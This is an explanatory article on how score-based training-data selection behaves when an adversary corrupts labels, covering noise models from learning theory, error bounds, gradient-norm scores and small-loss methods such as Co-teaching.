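# Selecting training data when labels have been corrupted by an adversary

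## How training data are selected, and what a wrong label does to a network

Data selection, in machine learning, is the choice of which training examples a model sees and how often. The simplest procedure shows the model every example equally often. Many training pipelines instead compute a *score* for each example, then either drop low-scoring examples or show high-scoring ones more often. Common scores measure how badly a model currently does on the example. This is reasonable when the labels are correct, since a model has little left to learn from an example it already gets right. But a model may also do badly on an example because the label is wrong, and then the selection favours the errors. An adversary who chooses which labels to falsify can exploit this.

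### From a labelled example to a training step

In supervised classification, a data set holds N pairs, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, such as a photograph and one of ten class names. A neural network with adjustable weights w turns an input into a probability for each class. The *loss* of one example, fᵢ(w), measures how far those probabilities are from the given label. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. If the label is "cat", the loss is about 0.11 when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

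The *gradient* of the loss, ∇fᵢ(w), has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew. Its length, the gradient norm, measures how hard the example pulls on the network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws an example at random, or in practice a small batch, and takes a step that lowers its loss:

w ← w − η ∇fᵢ(w),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One pass through the data is an epoch, and training often takes a hundred or more. Since every example has the same chance of coming up, the steps on average follow the gradient of the mean loss over the whole data set, which goes by the name of empirical risk.

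This procedure does not check whether a label is correct. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "frog", its loss is small when the network predicts "frog", and each training step on that photograph shifts the weights toward that prediction.

### Pruning and sampling

A score has two uses. *Data pruning* trains only on the fraction α of the data with the best scores, called the keep fraction, which changes the training objective. *Importance sampling* keeps all N examples but draws example i with probability qᵢ instead of 1/N, and multiplies its step by 1/(Nqᵢ) to compensate. An example drawn three times as often as before then moves the weights a third as far each time, so the expected step and the training objective stay the same, but the noise in the steps changes.

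*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026), a preprint that provides much of the recent evidence on selection under wrong labels, gives two reasons for selecting training data. Data sets keep growing, so uniform passes over all of the data may take too much compute, and some examples carry more information than others. The thousandth easy picture of a truck has a gradient close to zero and barely changes the weights, whereas a picture on the border between two classes still changes them. The scores used to select examples can take little compute to produce. They often come from a *proxy model*, a small network trained briefly on the same data, and in the preprint's experiments three proxies added 2–4% to the compute needed for training.

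### Twenty examples, five of them wrong

Four quantities describe how selecting by score affects a data set with wrong labels. We can compute all four for a toy set of 20 examples, five of which have wrong labels. The *corruption rate* ε is the fraction of training examples whose labels are wrong, here 5/20 = 0.25. Suppose a proxy model gives the scores below, where a higher score means a larger loss, and whoever selects the data sees only these scores.

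| Score | Examples with a wrong label | Examples with a right label |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 11 |

With a keep fraction of 0.25, a pruning rule that favours high scores keeps the five examples with scores 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4. Four of these have wrong labels, so the *subset contamination*, the fraction of the kept subset whose labels are wrong, is 4/5 = 0.8. Five examples drawn at random would include 1.25 wrong labels on average, a contamination of 0.25, which equals ε.

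Suppose a sampler draws examples with probability proportional to their scores. The scores sum to 50, and the five wrong examples contribute 7 + 6 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 25. The *visit share*, the fraction of training steps spent on corrupted examples, is therefore 25/50 = 0.5, against 0.25 under uniform sampling. In 1,000 steps, the network trains on wrong labels about 500 times instead of 250. Visit share does not account for the size of each step, which varies a good deal here. The example with score 7 has qᵢ = 0.14 and a multiplier of about 0.36, while an example with score 1 has qᵢ = 0.02 and a multiplier of 2.5.

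The last quantity, the *corruption-detection AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well the scores as a whole rank wrong examples above right ones. It equals the fraction of pairs, each made of one wrong example and one right one, in which the wrong example has the higher score. The 5 wrong examples and 15 right ones make 75 pairs. The wrong examples with scores 7, 6 and 6 each score higher than all 15 right ones, which gives 45 pairs. The one with score 4 scores higher than 14 right ones, and the one with score 2 scores higher than 11. The total is 70 pairs out of 75, an AUROC of about 0.93. A score unrelated to the errors would give an AUROC near 0.5.

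An AUROC of 0.93 is excellent for someone who uses the scores to find and delete errors, but bad for someone who keeps the highest-scoring examples. Unlike the AUROC, contamination depends on the keep fraction. When ten examples are kept instead of five, the toy subset holds all five wrong labels and five right ones, so contamination falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Keeping the five lowest-scoring examples would give a contamination of zero here, but those are the examples that the proxy found easiest.

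### Shared patterns first, single labels later

The harm a wrong label does depends partly on when the network fits it during training. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that standard networks can fit wrong labels, which people had long doubted. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained the networks with unchanged settings. Without explicit regularization, a small Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, where guessing gives 10%. The same network trained on the true labels, also without explicit regularization, scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% on random training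 labels and 0.11% on the test images. Random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor. When they randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as the share of random labels grew.

So high training accuracy does not show that the labels are correct. These networks did what is called *memorization*, which means fitting the given label of an individual example instead of a pattern shared with others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the result as a puzzle, because classical theory says that a class of models rich enough to fit anything should do poorly on new data. Calling it pure memorization slightly overstates it, though. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks pre-trained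 on random labels learn properties of the images, which sometimes helps and sometimes hurts when the same network goes on to new examples.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks learn real data and noise. They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. With noise, the examples differed much less, as one would expect if the network had to fit each of them separately. In another experiment, they randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before accuracy on the noisy training set became high, and then fell. They concluded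 that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. They also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, slows memorization with little loss of performance on real data. Zhang and colleagues had found that a network with dropout and weight decay still fitted 91% of ImageNet's random labels, so this kind of regularization seems to delay memorization more than prevent it.

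*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves, for a simplified case, why a network learns correct labels before wrong ones. Each input has a signal shared by its whole class and a private part that is random and different for every example. There are two classes, and fewer than half the labels in each are flipped at random. Correctly labelled examples all push the weights the same way along the shared signal, and flipped ones push the opposite way. If the toy set above had two classes, that would be 15 pushes against 5. Only the example itself pushes the weights along its private part. At the end of the first stage, the network classifies every correctly labelled example correctly and also assigns every flipped example to its *true* class. By then the correctly labelled examples have smaller losses and push less. The flipped ones keep pushing, the private parts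 gain influence relative to the signal, and the network eventually fits a constant share of the wrong labels.

The proof is better read as describing a mechanism than as guaranteeing an effect in practice, because its conditions are far from realistic. It assumes that the input dimension is larger than the square of the number of examples. For CIFAR-10, that would require billions of pixel values per image, but each image has 3,072. The proof also derives the damage to test accuracy only for test inputs that reuse the parts unique to individual training inputs.

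Recent measurements on an ordinary network fit the mechanism well. Horváth and colleagues trained a VGG-19 network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs with uniform sampling. With correct labels, it ended at 93.7% test accuracy. With 25% of the labels flipped at random, it reached 84.8% in its best epoch but ended at 77.7%, when it gave 56% of the corrupted examples their wrong label. It learned most of these wrong labels late, as the learning rate fell. The 84.8% is optimistic because they picked the best epoch on the test set. Even so, it is about nine points below the result with correct labels, and accuracy fell another seven points afterwards, so late memorization explains only part of the loss. The choice of which labels to flip also matters. When the flipped labels were on the examples with the largest gradients under a separate model, the network fitted 94–97%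 of them.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, checked that this late fitting is memorization. In 89 runs on MNIST, they measured how much a network's predictions reveal about the wrong labels once the true class is known. This quantity rose on the training set as memorization went on but stayed near zero on held-out digits with fresh wrong labels drawn by the same rule, so what the network learned from the wrong labels did not generalize beyond the examples that carried them. The study covers one small architecture and synthetic noise.

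Liu and Lu (2026) report contrary evidence in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 with some of the answers wrong, and computed each step from the entire training set. In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong answers rose slightly ahead of accuracy on the right ones, and this held for several optimizers. They attribute this to the larger gradient that a wrongly labeled example can supply. Modular addition is an unusual test case because networks often memorize the right answers too, long before they find the rule, so early on there may be no shared pattern to learn from. But Liu and Lu report the same early order on MNIST, which makes the full-batch steps the more likely cause, and training on large data sets normally uses small batches. They also found that with 80% of the answers wrong, the network had still learned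 the correct rule internally, although memorization hid it. Keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights recovered nearly perfect test accuracy.

The more troubling exception for selection concerns errors that are not random, and the errors an adversary chooses need not look random. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected images that a web search had returned under the wrong class name, had three to five people check each one, and built training sets with up to 80% errors of this kind. They then measured how far validation accuracy fell from its best value during training to its final value. With random flips, the drop grew large as the noise increased. With web errors it was much smaller, and on a set of 196 car models it was close to zero. They infer that networks may not learn patterns first on such data. This evidence is indirect, because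 the drop would also be small if memorizing web errors did little harm, and their networks did end up more accurate when trained with web errors than with random flips. Still, *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) makes the compatible observation that methods that assume networks fit clean labels first often work better on random noise than on noise that depends on the class or the image.

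### How common label errors are

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) measured label error rates in ten widely used data sets. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a random sample if there were too many to review. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

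The estimated error rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 2.9% for the IMDB film reviews, 5.83% for the ImageNet validation set, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of some 50 million sketches. The mean across all ten datasets was 3.3%. These are lower bounds, since nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. Most of the estimates are for test sets, and the error rates in the training sets may be higher or lower.

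Careless labelling can produce far higher error rates. CIFAR-10N provides new human labels for the CIFAR-10 images, and Horváth and colleagues report that 40% of the labels in its noisiest version are wrong. Experiments on selection mostly corrupt at least 10% of labels, well above the error rates Northcutt and colleagues found in most benchmarks. These experiments also mostly flip labels at random, whereas the errors Northcutt and colleagues confirmed were mainly systematic, with one class mistaken for a similar one.

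## What an adversary may do to the labels

The corruption rate ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong, regardless of which examples they belong to. If 5 of 20 labels are wrong, the errors may be random, or an adversary may have chosen them to do the most damage. Learning theory and robust statistics have separate contamination models for these cases, and the highest accuracy any learner can reach differs greatly between them.

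Most of them start from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the clean setting that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Inputs come independently from a distribution D. A target function from a known class gives each input its correct label, usually one of two. The learner receives a sample of labelled examples and must, with high probability, return a classifier that errs on only a small fraction of new inputs from D.

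### Errors that fall by chance

In *random classification noise*, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, each label flips independently with the same probability ε, below 1/2. The correct label is still the more likely one at every input, and more data reduces the effect of the noise. Kearns proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from statistical queries (estimated averages over the data instead of individual examples), the class can also be learned under this noise, with a larger sample and a longer running time. Selection experiments use similar uniform flips. Horváth and colleagues, for example, give a random fraction ε of the CIFAR-10 images one of the nine other labels.

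Under *Massart noise*, an adversary sets the probability of a label flip for each input, anywhere from zero to a cap ε below 1/2. This is like tossing a coin for each example that, with probability ε, lets the adversary choose whether to flip the label. Efficient learning becomes harder because an algorithm can no longer correct for a single known rate. But the right label is still more likely than the wrong one for every input, so a learner with unlimited data and computing time can get arbitrarily close to the target.

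### Errors that an adversary places

*Agnostic noise* caps the average flip rate instead of the rate at each input. The adversary labels the examples with any function, possibly a random one, that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of D. It can therefore concentrate all the errors on one kind of input, where half or all of the labels may be wrong. In *nasty classification noise*, the adversary sees the sample before changing a fraction ε of its labels.

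The other models also let the adversary change inputs. Under *malicious noise*, which Valiant defined in 1985 and Kearns and Li analysed in 1993, each example is genuine with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the adversary supplies any input with any label. When it does so, as Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, point out, it knows the examples that came before but not those still to come. *Huber's mixture*, from a 1964 paper in statistics, is similar. The learner receives independent draws from

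(1 − ε)D + εE,

where the adversary chooses the distribution E. In both models, chance decides which places in the sample go bad, so the genuine examples are still a fair sample from D.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) defines *nasty noise*, in which the adversary sees the whole sample, chooses which examples to remove and replaces them with its own. The number it may replace is random and averages εN. In robust statistics, including the 2019 survey by Diakonikolas and Kane, the same model with the number fixed at εN is called *strong contamination*. The adversary can remove the rare examples that a learner most depends on, so the remaining genuine data is no longer a fair sample.

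| Model | Who picks the bad examples | What changes | What the adversary sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | Labels | There is no adversary |
| Massart noise | Chance; the adversary may decline | Labels | The target and D |
| Agnostic noise | The adversary | Labels | The target and D |
| Nasty classification noise | The adversary | Labels | The whole sample |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Inputs and labels | The target, D and earlier examples |
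| Huber's mixture | Chance | Inputs and labels | The target and D |
| Nasty noise, strong contamination | The adversary | Inputs and labels | The whole sample |

### Two worlds that produce the same data

An adversary who can concentrate errors can make the true labels unrecoverable. For example, in a set of 10,000 mushroom photographs labeled "edible" or "poisonous", a corruption rate of ε = 0.1 lets the adversary change 1,000 labels. Suppose 2,000 of the photographs, a fraction 2ε, show one unfamiliar species, and only their labels indicate whether it is edible.

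Suppose the species is edible, and the adversary picks 1,000 of its 2,000 photographs at random and relabels them "poisonous". Alternatively, suppose the species is poisonous, and the adversary relabels a random 1,000 as "edible". In both cases the learner receives the same 8,000 correct examples and 2,000 photographs of the species, a random half labelled "edible" and the rest "poisonous". The two data sets have exactly the same probability distribution, so the learner cannot tell the cases apart, whatever score, proxy model or amount of computation it uses.

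Each of these 2,000 photographs has a wrong label in one world and a right label in the other, so if the ones a filter keeps have contamination c in the first world, they have contamination 1 − c in the second. For example, a filter might keep 2,500 photographs overall, including 500 of the species, with 400 labeled "edible" and 100 labeled "poisonous". The contamination of the whole subset is then 100/2,500 = 0.04 if the species is edible and 400/2,500 = 0.16 if it is poisonous. The average is 0.10, the same as for a random subset. Any filter that keeps the species at its natural share of 20% has this average, so it can't be cleaner than random selection in both worlds. To be cleaner in both, a filter has to keep the species at a lower share. Dropping all 2,000 photographs would leave a perfectly clean subset, but a model trained on it would have no evidence about a fifth of the inputs it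 will receive.

The same argument applies to the trained classifier. If it labels a fraction p of the species "edible", it is wrong on 0.2(1 − p) of all inputs in the first world and on 0.2p in the second. These error rates sum to 0.2, or 2ε, so the error is at least ε in one of the worlds.

Massart noise excludes this construction because it keeps every input's flip rate below 1/2. The same number of wrong labels, spread thinly across inputs, would do no lasting harm to a learner with enough data. The construction also requires that the learner be unable to rule out either world. A few trusted labels for the species would show which world is the real one, and so would a reliable rule that carries over from related species.

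### How much error is unavoidable

The bound in the literature is often 2ε instead of ε, and Blanc (2026) explains the difference in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. In the original proof by Bshouty and colleagues, the two possible targets disagree on a single input that recurs throughout the data, as if all 2,000 photographs were copies of one picture. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input must choose p = 0 or p = 1, so it errs on 2ε for one of the targets. Empirical risk minimization, which picks the function in the class that disagrees with the fewest given labels, comes close to this error, so 2ε is essentially the best guarantee for such classifiers. A classifier that may answer at random can say "edible" half the time and err on only ε. Blanc proves that for every class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is,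 some learner comes arbitrarily close to ε. He also shows that when no single input is common, a classifier with fixed answers can do about as well. Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so ε is the more relevant figure for them.

Under malicious noise the adversary is weaker because it cannot alter the genuine examples. Let the contested species have a share m of D. Genuine photographs of it then make up (1 − ε)m of the sample. To balance them, the adversary must add as many with the opposite label, but it controls only a fraction ε of the sample. The largest share it can contest therefore satisfies (1 − ε)m = ε, which gives m = ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.11 when ε is 0.1. Flipping a label has twice the effect, since it removes a right label and adds a wrong one. Kearns and Li proved the corresponding bound for learning. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states this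 as a limit on the noise rate, where the highest malicious rate at which a learner can still reach error e is just below e/(1 + e), whatever the sample size.

| Model | Smallest guaranteed error, fixed answers | The same, random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise, Massart noise | 0 | 0 |
| Agnostic noise, nasty classification noise | 2ε (0.20) | ε (0.10) |
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε) (0.11) | half of that (0.06) |
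| Nasty noise | 2ε (0.20) | 3ε/2 (0.15), or ε (0.10) if the learner knows D |

The figures in brackets are for ε = 0.1, and all are limits that learners approach as the data grow. The last row has two values for random answers because an adversary who can replace inputs can also hide how common the contested inputs are. Blanc shows that a trustworthy sample of unlabeled inputs is enough to reduce the error from 3ε/2 to ε. A learner already has such a sample when the adversary can change only the labels.

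These numbers measure error against the true labels. Some work on agnostic learning measures it against the corrupted labels, and by that standard empirical risk minimization already achieves about ε, as Blanc notes. The achievable error rates assume a class of functions that is small relative to the sample. Networks that can fit 50,000 random labels hardly meet that assumption, so for them only the lower bounds are informative.

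### Does it help to see the data first?

An *oblivious* adversary must decide how to corrupt each possible example before the sample is drawn, while an *adaptive* adversary decides after seeing it. Agnostic noise is oblivious, and nasty classification noise is its adaptive counterpart. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difference essentially does not matter for algorithms that use statistical queries, or for adversaries who only add examples.

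Blanc and Valiant extended this to all the usual types of corruption. Given an algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary with n examples, they collect a larger sample of m, let the adaptive adversary corrupt it, and run the algorithm on n examples drawn from it at random. A small example shows why adaptivity helps the adversary so little. Suppose the data are fair coin flips, and the adaptive adversary may change up to half of them. It turns over every coin showing the less common side, so the sample ends up all heads or all tails with equal probability. No single oblivious strategy gives that result, but an oblivious adversary can reproduce it exactly by tossing a coin beforehand to choose between "all heads" and "all tails". Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, a randomized oblivious adversary can always imitate the adaptive one to within a small error.

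The price is the size of m, which in their theorem grows as

n⁴ (ln d)² / δ⁴,

where d is the number of forms an example can take after corruption and δ is the difference in outcome one is willing to accept. With ten classes and changes to labels only, d is 10. Protecting an algorithm that uses 1,000 examples, with δ = 0.1, would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ examples, up to a constant factor. This equivalence concerns what is learnable in principle and offers nothing to someone with 50,000 images.

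The bound may be loose, but some increase in the number of observations is unavoidable. In Blanc and Valiant's example, the learner estimates how many of M possible values a uniform distribution takes, and the adversary can delete observations. Roughly √M observations are enough against an oblivious adversary, but the learner needs roughly M against an adaptive one. For another task, no increase is large enough. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that adaptive adversaries who add examples are strictly stronger than oblivious ones for learning classes of probability distributions. This does not contradict the equivalence, because the task has infinitely many possible observations, which makes d infinite.

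An adversary's power to choose which examples to corrupt can matter more than its ability to see the data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models for efficient algorithms. If an algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs, a class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with the error rising from e to about e(1 − ε) + ε. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient algorithm can learn certain classes well at some rate of malicious noise, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on them under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. These classes are artificial, and the gap shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate for algorithms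 that ignore contradictory pairs (the same input with both labels). Blanc and Valiant show that malicious noise is equivalent to Huber's mixture, again up to sample size, so the adversary's knowledge of the sample cannot explain the gap. That leaves its power to choose which genuine examples to remove.

### The label-only model in selection research

Horváth and colleagues assume that an adversary may change the labels of any εN training examples, with ε below 1/2, but not the inputs. The adversary may choose both the examples and the new labels as an arbitrary function of the data. The only restriction on timing is that the corruption must be final before the proxies are drawn at random. They say their results hold under Huber's contamination model, but that is a different model. Elsewhere in the paper they use a better name, the label-only version of strong contamination. With two classes,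 it is nasty classification noise.

The difference is visible in their experiments. In one setting, their high-norm flips mislabel the 25% of images with the largest gradients under a separate network trained on clean labels. The 75% that keep their correct labels include none of those images, so they are far from a representative sample. A Huber adversary cannot choose which genuine examples survive, but it can add invented images, which the label-only adversary cannot. A guarantee proved for one of these models therefore does not automatically hold for the other.

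The timing condition matters because a proxy depends on its random starting weights and on the order in which it sees the data. An adversary who knew these could compute the scores that a given corruption would produce, and keep adjusting the labels until the wrong ones scored well. In a real pipeline, whoever selects the data should therefore draw the random seeds only after the labels arrive. The experiments reuse the same three seeds in most runs, which is harmless because none of the corruptions exploits them.

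Horváth and colleagues also specify that the adversary wants to lower the final model's accuracy in general, rather than plant one particular mistake. The defender has no trusted examples and may only select examples, never relabel them. The paper treats two stronger adversaries as out of scope and does not test them: one who has the realized proxies, and one who optimizes the corruption against the way proxies are trained. The timing condition rules out the first but not the second, who could train imitation proxies on the data and choose the corrupted labels before the real proxies exist. The formal assumption therefore allows attacks that the experiments do not cover, including those built around a known filter.

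### Loss-aligned corruption

The failure of loss-based selection depends on a further condition. Horváth and colleagues call a corruption *loss-aligned* if the loss under a briefly trained proxy has a corruption-detection AUROC of at least 3/4, so that wrong labels mostly have larger losses than right ones. They chose 3/4 because it is the lowest AUROC at which they can prove that, for some keep fraction, keeping the highest-loss examples gives a subset no cleaner than a random one. The toy set of 20 examples meets this condition, with an AUROC of 0.93.

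Several realistic cases also lack the property. When high-norm flips corrupted 25% of the CIFAR-10 labels, a single proxy's loss had an AUROC of 0.93. On the human labels of CIFAR-10N, the AUROC was 0.82 for the majority vote, which is wrong for 9% of the images, and 0.85 for the noisiest version. Horváth and colleagues report that Food-101, a set of food photographs with ambiguous labels, lacks the property too. That claim is weaker because nobody has recorded which Food-101 labels are wrong, so the AUROC cannot be computed.

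Loss alignment does not remove the ambiguity between the two mushroom worlds. A proxy that sees equal numbers of both labels for the species can do little better than give each a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If the other 8,000 photographs have smaller losses, every wrong label has a higher loss than at least 8,000 of the 9,000 right ones, so the AUROC is at least 0.89 in either world. Both corruptions are therefore loss-aligned, but a filter still cannot tell which half of the species to keep, because the right and wrong labels within it have about the same loss.

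An adversary also need not produce loss-aligned errors. Suppose the species had 1,000 photographs instead of 2,000, and the adversary relabelled all of them. All 1,000 examples would then share the same wrong label, and networks tend to learn shared patterns early. A briefly trained proxy would probably fit these labels about as fast as the right ones, so their losses would not stand out. This corruption stays within the budget of the label-only model and violates only the extra assumption.

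Horváth and colleagues propose a way to check the assumption before training without any clean labels. The check flags an example as corrupted if every proxy gives its label a probability below one half, then computes the AUROC as if the flags were correct. Under the high-norm flips, it flagged 23% of the data when 25% was corrupt, and 88% of the flagged labels were wrong. It estimated an AUROC of 0.98 for a single proxy's loss, while the true value was 0.93. But if the proxies had learned the wrong label for the relabelled species, they would give that label a probability above one half on all 1,000 mislabelled examples, and the check would count them as clean.

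## Why the largest gradients often belong to wrong labels

Wrong labels often produce the largest gradients because the gradient of the loss depends on the gap between the network's prediction and the given label, and a wrong label usually makes that gap large.

### The gradient of one labelled example

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the *logits* z₁, …, z_C. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

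pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

so the loss for a given label c is

f = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

We get the gradient by differentiating with respect to each logit zₖ. The first term contributes −1 when k is the given label and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore p − y, where y is the *one-hot* label, a vector with a 1 for the given class and 0 for every other.

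Three pictures, with the classes cat, dog and frog, show how the norm of this vector behaves.

| Picture | Prediction p | Given label | p − y | Norm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, right label | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | cat | (−0.05, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous, right label | (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | cat | (−0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wrong label | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | dog | (0.95, −0.97, 0.02) | 1.36 | 3.51 |

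The predictions in the first and last rows are the same, but changing the label from "cat" to "dog" multiplies the norm by 22. Unlike the loss, the norm has a maximum, √2 (about 1.41), and the wrong label brings it close to that. The EL2N score is this norm averaged over several networks early in training.

The norm mostly rises with the loss, but not always. Horváth and colleagues show that it lies between √(C/(C−1)) · (1 − p_c) and √2 · (1 − p_c). With three classes, the two factors are 1.22 and 1.41. Suppose one network output gives the label a probability of 0.40 and splits the rest evenly between the other two classes, while another gives the label 0.45 and puts the rest on a single class. The first has the larger loss but the smaller norm, 0.73 compared with 0.78.

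### From the logits to the weights

Training updates the weights, and their gradient depends on the input as well as on p − y. The last layer computes z = Wh + b, where h is the vector of features that the earlier layers extract from the picture. The gradient with respect to W is (p − y)hᵀ, and its norm is the norm of p − y times the norm of h. If h has norm 10 for all three pictures, the gradient norms are about 0.6, 6.9 and 13.6. If h has norm 20 for the ambiguous picture instead, its gradient norm is 13.9, slightly above that of the picture with the wrong label.

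Over all layers, the gradient is

∇f = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇zₖ,

where ∇zₖ is the gradient of logit k with respect to every weight in the network. Its norm depends on the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, point out that if the vectors are roughly orthogonal and similar in size across classes and examples, the full norm is roughly proportional to the norm of p − y. Their experiments suggest that this becomes accurate after a few epochs. At any given moment neither h nor ∇zₖ depends on the label, so relabelling a picture changes only p − y. Comparisons between different pictures also involve their features.

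Paul and colleagues also give a reason to want examples with large gradients. When an example is removed from a training step, the rate at which the loss falls on any other example changes by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. An example with a small gradient is therefore safe to drop at that step. The bound covers only the size of an example's influence, not whether it helps, and a wrong label can have a large harmful influence.

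### When a large gradient does not mean a wrong label

Horváth and colleagues' main test used high-norm flips to corrupt 25% of the CIFAR-10 labels. Under one proxy, the average loss of a corrupted example was 2.86 times the average over all images and about 7.5 times the average for correctly labelled images. The images themselves could be partly responsible, because those chosen for flipping had large gradients even with their right labels. Another of their corruptions separates the effect of the label from that of the image. It mislabels the 25% of images on which a separate network's margin, the lead of the right class over its rivals, fluctuated most during training. Most of these images had small gradients before the flip. Keeping the quarter of the data with the highest EL2N scores still gave a subset with 87% wrong labels, about the same as under high-norm flips, so a wrong label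 is enough to produce a high score even on an image that would otherwise have a low one.

The largest gradients often belong to wrong labels only during a certain period of training. An untrained network gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C, so with three classes the norm of p − y is about 0.82 whatever the label. Differences in the full gradient norm then come mainly from the inputs. Paul and colleagues found that gradient norms computed at initialization were a poor basis for choosing which examples to keep. An earlier version of their paper had reported the opposite because of a bug in a software library.

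The signal disappears again once the network has memorized the wrong label. If its prediction for the mislabelled cat moves to (0.03, 0.95, 0.02), the norm falls to 0.06, the same as for the correctly labelled picture it has learned.

Rare examples are a harder problem because more careful timing does not solve it. Suppose the picture in the last row is in fact a dog of an unusual breed that looks like a cat and appears nowhere else in the data. The prediction and the given label are unchanged, and the gradient formula does not include the true label, so the norm is still 1.36.

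Such examples can be worth memorizing. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Vitaly Feldman, 2020) models data as a mixture of many subpopulations. As Paul and colleagues summarize the result, memorizing the only training example of a subpopulation can improve accuracy on new data if the subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/N or more. If a tenth of 50,000 training images come from 5,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000, about 1,840 of these kinds will appear exactly once. Those kinds make up 3.7% of new images, so a filter that removes all the single examples could lower accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points.

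Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) found that classifiers for standard image data lost accuracy when trained without the examples they memorize most. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an example is memorized and how large its gradient is early in training. Gradient norms are therefore a poor guide to which rare examples are worth keeping.

Ambiguous pictures weaken the rule differently, because their labels hardly affect the norm. Relabelling the middle picture in the table as "dog" raises its norm only from 0.69 to 0.72. On Food-101, where many labels are ambiguous, Horváth and colleagues found that training on the half of the data with the highest EL2N scores gave 74.2% accuracy, against 82.7% for a random half. The opposite choice, training on the half whose given labels had the widest margins, gave 77.8%, which was also worse than random.

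### Small-loss selection

If wrong labels tend to have large losses, one response is *small-loss selection*, which trains on the examples with small losses and assumes they are correctly labelled. It relies on networks learning shared patterns before individual labels, and it can reinforce its own mistakes. Once a network starts to fit a wrong label, the loss on that example falls, so the method selects it again, and further training lowers the loss more.

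*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with two networks that start from different random weights. They train on each small batch of examples as follows.

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Each network picks the fraction R of the batch with the smallest losses.
3. Each network takes a training step on the examples the *other* one picked.
4. After each epoch T, R decreases according to R(T) = 1 − ε · min(T/10, 1).

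With batches of 128 and a corruption rate of 0.45, each network picks about 99 examples in epoch 5 and 70 from epoch 10 on. The method keeps nearly every example at first, when the networks have memorized little, and keeps fewer as they memorize more. The exchange helps when the two networks make different mistakes. If one network has begun to fit a wrong label, that example may still have a large loss under the other network, which then excludes it from the first network's next step.

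The schedule requires the corruption rate. Han and colleagues assumed this rate was known and suggested estimating it from validation data when it is not. They compared Co-teaching with ordinary training and with MentorNet, an earlier small-loss method without the exchange. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
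|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels, to any other class | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50% of labels, to any other class | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
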